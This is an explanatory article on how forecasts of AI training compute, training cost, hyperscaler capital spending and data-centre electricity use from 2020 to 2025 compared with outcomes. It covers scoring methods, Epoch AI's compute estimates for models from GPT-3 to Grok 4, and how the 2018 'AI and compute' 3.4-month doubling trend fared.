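# How forecasts of AI training compute, training cost and capital spending compared with outcomes, 2020 to 2025

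## What counts as a forecast of AI inputs, and how is it scored?

Forecasts of AI inputs are predictions of how much computing power, money or electricity will go into artificial intelligence. Capability forecasts instead concern what AI systems will be able to do, such as the score a model will reach on a test or the year in which an AI system first performs a particular task.

OpenAI researchers argued in *AI and compute* (2018) that AI progress comes from better algorithms, data and computing power ("compute"), and that compute is worth tracking because it is the only one that is easy to count. They also wrote that within many fields more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. If so, a good forecast of inputs is also a partial forecast of abilities.

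### Four inputs and their units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run that produces a model, excluding earlier experiments. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. OpenAI's researchers used the petaFLOPS-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. They rounded this to 10^20.

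Forecasters state growth either as a doubling time or as a growth factor, the number of times larger a quantity becomes in a year. For a doubling time of *d* months, the growth factor is 2^(12/*d*). The 3.4-month doubling time in *AI and compute* therefore means growth of 2^3.53, or about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI described this as "roughly a factor of 10", but over five years the two rates differ by a factor of two. *Trends in AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020, or about 5-fold growth a year. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for computer hardware, has a two-year doubling time, which is a growth factor of only 1.4.

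Training cost is harder to pin down, because several defensible definitions give very different numbers. The amortized cost counts only the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that chips lose value by 0.14 powers of ten a year as newer chips do more work for the same price. A chip is then worth about 72 percent of its purchase price after one year. Their formula is

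amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. A run that occupies brand-new chips for 90 days thus costs about 8 percent of what the chips cost to buy, before electricity.

The cloud-price cost is a simpler measure that multiplies chip-hours by the hourly market price of renting a chip. It is about twice as high on average, and Cottier and colleagues expect it to be too high for the largest models, whose developers mostly own their chips or rent them on private terms. A wider definition of cost also includes staff and experiments. For the four models Cottier and colleagues examined this way, researchers' pay, including shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total.

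Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. It includes the full price of the hardware, while a training cost includes only the share attributed to one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 had an amortized training cost of $40 million and that the hardware used to train it cost $800 million. The largest spenders are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, known as hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers. Their published capex totals also include buildings and machines unrelated to AI.

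Power is the rate of electricity use, usually measured in gigawatts (GW) for data centers. Energy is the amount used, measured over a year in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that all US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average draw of about 22 GW.

Companies announce data centers by the capacity of the site, but the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025) warns that this figure may not match the site's peak load or convert into its energy consumption, because sites have spare margin and servers are often idle. For 2030, the report assumes that AI servers run at 80 percent of their maximum computing capability while training models but at 20 percent while answering users' requests, so two sites with the same number of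 gigawatts can use quite different amounts of energy.

### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from many people and combine them. On Metaculus, participants answer a numerical question by drawing a probability curve over the possible answers. The site publishes a community prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, along with the 25th and 75th percentiles. Tournaments are sets of questions with prizes. In one group of questions, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), the median for an early date was 16,980 petaFLOPS-days, and the outcome was 13,500.

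Trend models fit a curve to past data and extend it. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Growing at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the cost would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Executives often forecast their own industry in interviews, and they can help make their forecasts come true. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024, well ahead of that trend. Companies also publish more formal forecasts of their own spending, called guidance.

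Analysts and agencies make up the last group. Stock analysts estimate what each hyperscaler will spend, and the average of their estimates is called the consensus. Public bodies and research laboratories mostly forecast electricity use. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, projected in its 2024 report that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028.

### From a forecast to a score

The basic measure is the outcome ratio, the outcome divided by the forecast. A value above 1 means the forecast was too low. For the compute question above, the ratio is 13,500 ÷ 16,980, or 0.8. For a question in Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, where the community's median was $127.7 million and the outcome was $178 million, it is 1.4. Ratios suit quantities that multiply from year to year better than differences do, because an error of $50 million is ten times the cost of a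 $5 million run but only 1% of the cost of a $5 billion run.

Many forecasts also state an interval, so they can be scored on whether the outcome fell inside it. It did for both of the questions just mentioned, whose intervals were 7,718 to 37,330 petaFLOPS-days and $60 million to $214 million. Those intervals cover the middle half of the community's probability, so a well-calibrated forecaster would miss half the time, compared with one time in ten for a 90 percent interval. Some ranges have no probability attached. Smith and colleagues give 521 to 843 TWh for 2030, with the ends calculated by setting every uncertain parameter to its lowest or highest value at once, as a "stress test". A forecast deserves less credit when the outcome falls inside such a range than when it falls inside a narrow band with a stated probability.

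Time error restates the outcome ratio as years of growth:

time error = ln(outcome ratio) ÷ ln(growth factor)

Suppose someone predicts a training cost of $100 million, the true figure is $500 million, and costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives. The outcome ratio is 5. The time error is ln 5 ÷ ln 3.5 = 1.61 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.3 years, so the forecast would have been correct for a date about 15 months earlier.

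The time error depends on the growth factor, which is itself an estimate. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues estimate, a five-fold miss on training cost is a time error of 1.8 years. A much smaller miss can produce the same time error when a quantity grows slowly. According to Berkeley Lab, US data centers used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, an average growth of 13 percent a year. At that pace, a forecast that is only 20 percent too low, an outcome ratio of 1.25, is also about 1.8 years behind. It therefore makes sense to give both the ratio, which measures the size of the mistake, and the time error, which allows comparison of mistakes about quantities that grow at different speeds.

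Mismatched definitions can produce errors of the same size. If someone checked a forecast of GPT-4's amortized cost against the purchase price of the hardware, the forecast would look 20 times too low. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that is an apparent error of 3.4 years, even if the forecaster made no mistake.

A score also needs something to compare it with. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a forecaster gave to what happened. Its *Scores FAQ* describes a "Baseline" version that compares this with a flat forecast, in which every answer on the scale is equally likely. Metaculus calls the flat forecast "pretty easy to beat". It is especially easy to beat for a quantity with a long record of growth, because nobody who had seen the record would think all values equally likely.

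Two naive rivals are tougher. "No change" repeats the latest known value. "The trend continues" multiplies that value by the recent growth factor for each year ahead. Take an invented case in which the most expensive run so far cost $40 million, costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, and the outcome two years later is $400 million:

| Forecast | Predicted cost | Outcome ratio | Time error |
|---|---|---|---|
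| No change | $40 million | 10 | 1.8 years behind |
| The trend continues | $490 million | 0.8 | 0.2 years ahead |
| A forecaster | $200 million | 2 | 0.6 years behind |

The forecaster easily beats a forecast of no change but does worse than an extrapolation of the past trend, so whatever they knew about chips or budgets made the prediction less accurate. The comparison is fair only if the trend is calculated from data available on the day of the forecast, because a growth rate measured afterwards includes information about the outcome. The choice of growth rate can change the result greatly. Over three years, 11.5-fold and 5-fold annual growth lead to figures that differ by a factor of 12.

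A forecast needs a date because a community prediction changes as participants update it. The last value before a question closes may reflect a year of news that came out after the first value was recorded.

### How a platform question resolves

A question resolves when the platform declares the answer. On Metaculus only administrators can do this, and they follow the written resolution criteria. A numerical question resolves to a value, or to "above" or "below" the range offered. A yes-or-no question resolves to Yes or No, so it has no outcome ratio. In Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), the community gave a 70 percent chance that someone would train a model with about 6 × 10^23 operations before the end of 2019. The answer was No. On the Baseline scale, a steady forecast of 70 percent scores −74 for a No and +48 for a Yes. The score for a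 No is the same whether the largest run fell just short of the threshold or was a tenth of it.

The outcome used to score a forecast can itself be an estimate. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a question about runs of at least 10^27 FLOP, resolves on developers' statements or on estimates by Epoch AI. The estimates in *AI and compute* were meant to be accurate only within a factor of two to three, so an outcome ratio of 1.5 based on estimates like these may not be a forecasting error. Historical electricity figures can also change. Smith and colleagues slightly lowered Berkeley Lab's figures for past years, mainly because reported chip shipments were lower and they made new assumptions about how much power AI servers draw.

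Metaculus excludes two kinds of question from forecasters' scores. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and it annuls a question when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. Annulment has existed only since April 2023, so an older question marked Ambiguous may be of either kind.

In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), the community gave a 90 percent chance that the government would find, before 2026, that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, so the forecast was never scored as right or wrong. On the same day, Metaculus resolved *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) as Yes, meaning that the government had revoked or materially amended its 2023 order on AI. The compute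 question was probably annulled because it relied on a government process that ended with the order, though the matching dates are only circumstantial evidence.

### Outcomes that move together

Metaculus warns that the score on a single question reveals little and that only totals over many questions are of interest. But errors in forecasts of AI inputs can be correlated, so many questions may provide only as much information as a few independent ones. If thirty-six forecasts were independent, like coin tosses, thirty misses in the same direction would be overwhelming evidence of bias. If instead each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* forecasts carry about as much information on the average error as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For thirty-six forecasts, that is 4.5 with a correlation of 0.2 and just under 2 with a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, adding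 more forecasts would never raise it above 2.

The errors in these forecasts are probably highly correlated. The dates in the petaFLOPS-day group all refer to one running maximum, which Metaculus later resolved at 31,700 and then 321,000, so an early surprise carries over into every later date. The four inputs also share causes, because a company that buys more chips raises its capex, can afford a larger and costlier training run, and needs more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter through new AI chips grew roughly six-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who forecast all four inputs in 2021 and did not foresee that surge would probably have been too low on all four because of that one mistake.

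In its tournaments, Metaculus typically changes the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others, especially those in a group. No one applies such weights across platforms, trend models, company guidance and agency reports, so a tally that mixes them will look like stronger evidence than it is unless the reader also considers how many separate surprises caused the misses.

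## How large and how costly were the biggest training runs of 2020 to 2025?

Between May 2020 and July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,700-fold, from roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 to roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Most of the figures in between are outsiders' estimates. The main source is Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models, labels its figures by confidence and revises them. *Power & grid demand*, a third-party dashboard that republishes the largest entries, shows newer values for two of the 2025 runs.

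| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Source and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | $4 million for hardware over the whole development | Epoch AI; cost from Cottier and colleagues |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 1.2 × 10^24 | no figure | Metaculus' recorded maximum; match to the model inferred |
| Minerva, built on PaLM (Google) | June 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 | no figure | Metaculus' recorded maximum; match to the model inferred |
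| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million amortized | Epoch AI, "Low-precision"; cost from Cottier and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million amortized | Epoch AI, "Low-precision"; cost from Cottier and colleagues |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26, later 3.2 × 10^26 | no figure | Epoch AI, "High-precision"; later value from *Power & grid demand* |
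| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, later 4 × 10^26 | $130 million to $1.2 billion at rental prices | Epoch AI, "Low-precision"; later value from *Power & grid demand*; cost from Epoch AI's ranges |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | Epoch AI; cost from Epoch AI, resting on vague company statements |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 are indirect. Epoch AI counts Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM among the record-breaking runs between GPT-3 and GPT-4. To settle its question on the largest run, Metaculus recorded a maximum of 13,500 petaFLOPS-days for 2021 and 31,700 for 2022, or 1.2 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The first figure is consistent with Megatron-Turing NLG, and the second with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific and mathematical text.

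### Estimating compute

A few developers publish their training compute. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to estimate it, and Epoch AI prefers the first when it has the details that method needs.

The first method counts operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, the shortcut is

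training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Each parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so the total is three times two. If developers pass over the same text more than once, each pass counts. Some models activate only a part of themselves for each token, and for those the formula needs the number of active parameters, which developers may not publish.

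Epoch AI's worked example is the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind current language models. It has 213 million parameters, and Google trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. The shortcut gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters that are tables of words, which the model looks up without doing arithmetic. In the much larger models that set records, these tables are a tiny share of the parameters, so the shortcut works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

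The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI estimates that utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

GPT-4 is the most important case, because OpenAI published neither its size nor its training data. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so 25,000 of them at full utilization would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. The total would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent utilization and 3.2 × 10^25 at 50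 percent. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore implies a utilization of about 33 percent.

If neither method is possible, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its score. It takes the median of these estimates across tests. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the true figures for models whose compute it knew and estimated them the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5. For example, DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24.

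If compute grows five-fold a year, an error of 2.2 times equals about half a year of growth, which is tolerable for checking a long-range forecast of inputs. The estimates are much less suitable for testing whether compute predicts capability, because they are based on test scores. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

Epoch AI's confidence labels are also an imprecise guide to the uncertainty in its compute estimates, because each label describes the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and data). Its documentation defines 90 percent intervals of 3 times either way for "Confident", 10 times for "Likely" and 31 times for "Speculative", and gives GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative". Applied to the GPT-4 compute estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that interval would run from 7 × 10^23, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10^26, more than Grok 4's, but the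 interval for compute alone may be much narrower. In its list of the largest runs, Epoch AI calls the same estimate "Low-precision". The leaked hardware details agree with the estimate but don't independently support it, since Epoch AI also relied on secondhand reports of GPT-4's hardware and training time.

### What counts as the cost

Gemini Ultra had a lower amortized cost than GPT-4, $30 million against $40 million, although it used 2.4 times as much compute. Google trained it on its own TPU chips, which it does not sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their value. For the TPU v4, the newest generation they priced, they estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 and a price of $12,119 for an equivalent Nvidia chip. The manufacturing cost leaves out Google's research and design costs, and the Nvidia price includes a seller's profit that Google does not pay. They used the geometric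 mean of the two, about $5,200, so the true value of the chips could be more than twice as high or less than half as high.

If both sets of chips were rented in the cloud at the same price per operation, Gemini Ultra's run would cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-4's, reversing their order by amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues found that costs at cloud prices were on average about twice the amortized costs, which would put GPT-4's run at about $80 million. The leaked hardware details imply 57 million chip-hours, so that total corresponds to a rental price of about $1.40 an hour for each A100.

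Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, go directly from operations to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Assuming a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, utilization of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for large runs of 2024 and 2025, a run the size of GPT-4's would cost between $25 million and $118 million. This nearly five-fold range reflects uncertainty about utilization and price, but not about the number of operations.

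The figure rises further if it includes the rest of a model's development. Cottier and colleagues assume that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They estimate that hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs for the four models they studied. If GPT-4 was within that range, its development cost about $140 million to $190 million in total, including staff and electricity.

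Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour would cost $490 million, the same as the estimated amortized cost of owning them, including 310 GWh of electricity. The match is limited evidence that the figure is right, because both calculations start from the same chip-hours. The rental calculation also assumes a narrow price range of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. Using the $1.50 to $3.00 range from Denain and Wu would give $370 million to $740 million.

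The compute estimate for Grok 4 is also hard to reconcile with the chip-hours. At the peak speed that Denain and Wu use, 246 million H100-hours would allow 8.8 × 10^26 operations, so reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require 57 percent utilization. Epoch AI calls 30 to 50 percent typical, which would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI could have reached the higher figure by doing some of the training with 8-bit numbers, which chips of this type process about 50 percent faster. Otherwise, the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is probably somewhat high.

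### Final runs are a small part of the budget

Final training runs account for a small part of developers' compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They found shares of 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, basic research, artificially generated training data and models that the companies never released.

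The OpenAI figure has the most uncertain denominator. Epoch AI used documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the $3 billion to get $5 billion. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on answering users' requests. With that included, final runs took about 7 percent of its total compute spending.

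MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only estimate at $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2 percent. Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound because they could not also remove the research spending on those models.

Spending on computing can therefore rise without the largest training run growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites projections that OpenAI's research and development compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Someone who correctly forecast OpenAI's 2025 budget but assumed that its next main model would grow in proportion would then have been wrong about the direction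 of the change.

### Why the figures after 2023 are estimates

Many developers stopped publishing details of their training runs. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have passed that mark but had no confirmed training details. The second group included Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

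The companies that matter most for forecasts of the largest run disclose the least. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch AI rates nine as "High-precision", 14 as "Low-precision" and 10 as "Speculative", and eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. None of the high-precision entries is a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Epoch AI took only one figure directly from a developer's announcement, the 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, a model from the start-up Inflection.

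Even the better estimates change. Epoch AI rated its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 "High-precision", but the later copy of its data in *Power & grid demand* has about 3.2 × 10^26. The lower value fits Musk's statement at the time, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, that pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data) had used ten times the compute of Grok 2. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2 is 3.0 × 10^25, and ten times that is 3.0 × 10^26.

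The estimate for GPT-4.5 changed much more. Epoch AI first inferred 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's test scores. For its study of OpenAI's spending, it instead assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. At 30 percent utilization, those ranges give 9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the low end exceeds the first estimate. *Power & grid demand* now lists 4 × 10^26, six times the first estimate, but this dashboard is a third party's copy and so is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's own pages. If that figure is right, GPT-4.5 and not Grok 3 was the largest run released in February 2025, and Epoch AI's statement that Grok 3 was the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP holds only because xAI released it slightly earlier that month.

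The definition of a training run has also become less clear. After pretraining, developers adjust a model in a phase called post-training, which can include reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. According to Epoch AI, most language model developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training.

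Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pretraining because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, so an operation in reinforcement learning costs roughly twice as much. A developer that shifts its budget towards reinforcement learning could therefore spend more on a model while recording fewer FLOP.

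There is also no agreed rule for what to include. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model used to write its training text. A similar question arises for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind published in 2017. They passed 10^23 FLOP three years before GPT-3, but most of that compute was used to simulate games to generate their own training data. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate of recent growth in the largest runs, which since 2018 is 4.2-fold a year without them and 3.3-fold with them.

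### Late 2025 and 2026

Grok 4's training run is still the largest known in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, more than a year after the model's release. An introductory page from Epoch AI puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 operations, a fifth of Grok 4's total. Companies disclose too little to tell whether anyone has trained a larger model without announcing it.

Much more is public about the hardware. Lee (2025) calculated in December 2025 that the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known data center, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If xAI used all of it to train one model for 90 days at 30 percent utilization, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times as much as Grok 4's.

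Estimates of all the chips a company uses are also improving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity available to five leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures don't show how much went into any single model.

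Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year, but needed many of them for experiments and for serving users. Some people have suggested that xAI had already completed a run of that size, but Transformer calls the claim dubious.

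For judging forecasts about 2026, 5 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore better treated as a minimum for the largest training run than as its actual size. A forecast well below it was too low, unless Grok 4 used much less compute than Epoch AI estimates. A forecast of 10^27 FLOP may have been too high, or a developer may have completed a run of that size without disclosing it.

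## What became of the 2018 estimate that training compute doubles every 3.4 months?

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in *AI and compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Later researchers with more data found nearly the same rate for the same years. But the estimate soon proved inaccurate as a forecast, and by 2025 an extrapolation of it was at least a thousand times too high.

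### What Amodei and Hernandez measured

*AI and Compute* plots 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were documented well enough for that compute to be estimated. The first is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, and the last are DeepMind's game programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from late 2017. Training AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaFLOPS-days. The text gives no number for AlphaGo Zero, but Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, puts it at 1,860 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 320,000 times AlexNet's compute, consistent with the headline figure in *AI and Compute* of a more than 300,000-fold rise. Doubling every two years would have produced a rise of about seven-fold over the same period.

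The published rate has changed slightly. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which appeared a day after the post, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months and adds that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations. Over the 93 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, using 3.5 months instead of 3.4 changes the projection by a factor of 1.7.

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and that with enough economic incentive it could last several more years, but they made no numerical forecast. They argued that the largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. They also expected cost and physics to limit the trend eventually, and warned that past trends could not show how long this one would last.

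Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a US congressional hearing in June 2018, "We expect this trend to continue" (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). In his written text, he said only that current technology allowed "substantial increases" each year for at least five years, but Carey quotes him as saying at the hearing that OpenAI expected the trend itself to continue for five years. Doubling every 3.5 months, the rate he cited, would have increased training compute about 145,000-fold by mid-2023, but the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 130-fold, from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4.

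### Extending the line

How far the estimate missed depends on where the extrapolated line starts. The miss is largest when the line starts at AlphaGo Zero, the highest point on OpenAI's chart. Lohn and Musser (2022) used a much lower trendline in *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their line projected that the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would use 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. The table extends both lines at the 3.4-month rate.

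| Largest known run | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Line from AlphaGo Zero | Lohn and Musser's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 8.9 × 10^25 (280 times too high) | 1.7 × 10^24 (5.5 times too high) |
| Minerva, June 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^28 (5,400 times) | 2.8 × 10^26 (100 times) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^28 (4,400 times) | 1.8 × 10^27 (85 times) |
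| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^31 (55,000 times) | 5.3 × 10^29 (1,100 times) |

Growing 11.5-fold a year, as the forecast implied, the line from AlphaGo Zero projected a training run of Grok 4's size for February 2021, about four and a half years too early. Lohn and Musser's line, growing at the same rate, projected it for autumn 2022, almost three years too early. If the largest runs keep growing about five-fold a year, developers will reach the compute that Lohn and Musser's line projected for July 2025 in late 2029, and will reach the AlphaGo Zero line's projection for the same month in 2032.

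The gap narrowed between Minerva and GPT-4, when record training compute rose nearly eight-fold in nine months, somewhat faster than OpenAI's rate. This was a single jump between two models, and the gap widened again afterwards.

### Early doubts about how long it could last

Carey asked in July 2018 when the trend would become unaffordable. He estimated that computation for AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. Compute was growing roughly ten-fold a year while its price fell ten-fold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise ten-fold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A private company willing to spend $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, could then keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for 5 to 6 years if it spent 1 percent of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project.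 Specialized chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 to 4 years, bringing his outer limit to ten years.

Carey made a small error in this calculation by using the number of years per ten-fold rise instead of the number of ten-fold rises per year. Correcting it shortens his periods by less than a tenth. He was right to offer them as upper bounds, but they were too loose to be of much use as a forecast. The trend ended long before spending came near his limits. Even Grok 4, at about $490 million, cost a fortieth of what he thought a private company might pay.

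Carey also calculated that, if the trend continued, the largest training run would exceed 7 million petaFLOPS-days within 3.5 years, or by early 2022. That was roughly his median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. His arithmetic was sound, but the growth rate did not hold, and Grok 4 used about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days in 2025.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a second guest post for AI Impacts, revised in February 2019, Garfinkel disputed the common view that the trend meant very capable systems would arrive sooner. Garfinkel argued that if people had underestimated the growth of compute, they had overestimated how much progress each unit of compute produced and how long the growth could last. Progress would therefore probably slow fairly soon, and observers would be disappointed by how far it had got.

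Garfinkel was right that the growth was hard to sustain. His expectation about progress fared worse, at least in the first test. GPT-3 used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, yet Lohn and Musser describe it as writing realistic text and passable programs, though OpenAI had not set out to teach it to program. One of Garfinkel's caveats helps explain this. OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, and he noted that the compute available to a typical talented researcher might matter more. Later measurements showed that this amount was still growing fast.

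Lohn and Musser made a more detailed argument from budgets. At Google's advertised rental price, a petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 even if the chips ran at full speed. If the trend continued, the largest training run would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021 and cost more than $450 million. By October 2022 it would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the entire US GDP. If the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser also estimated the supply of chips and found that by December 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. They concluded that the trend should break "within two to three years at the latest", and that it might already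 have done so.

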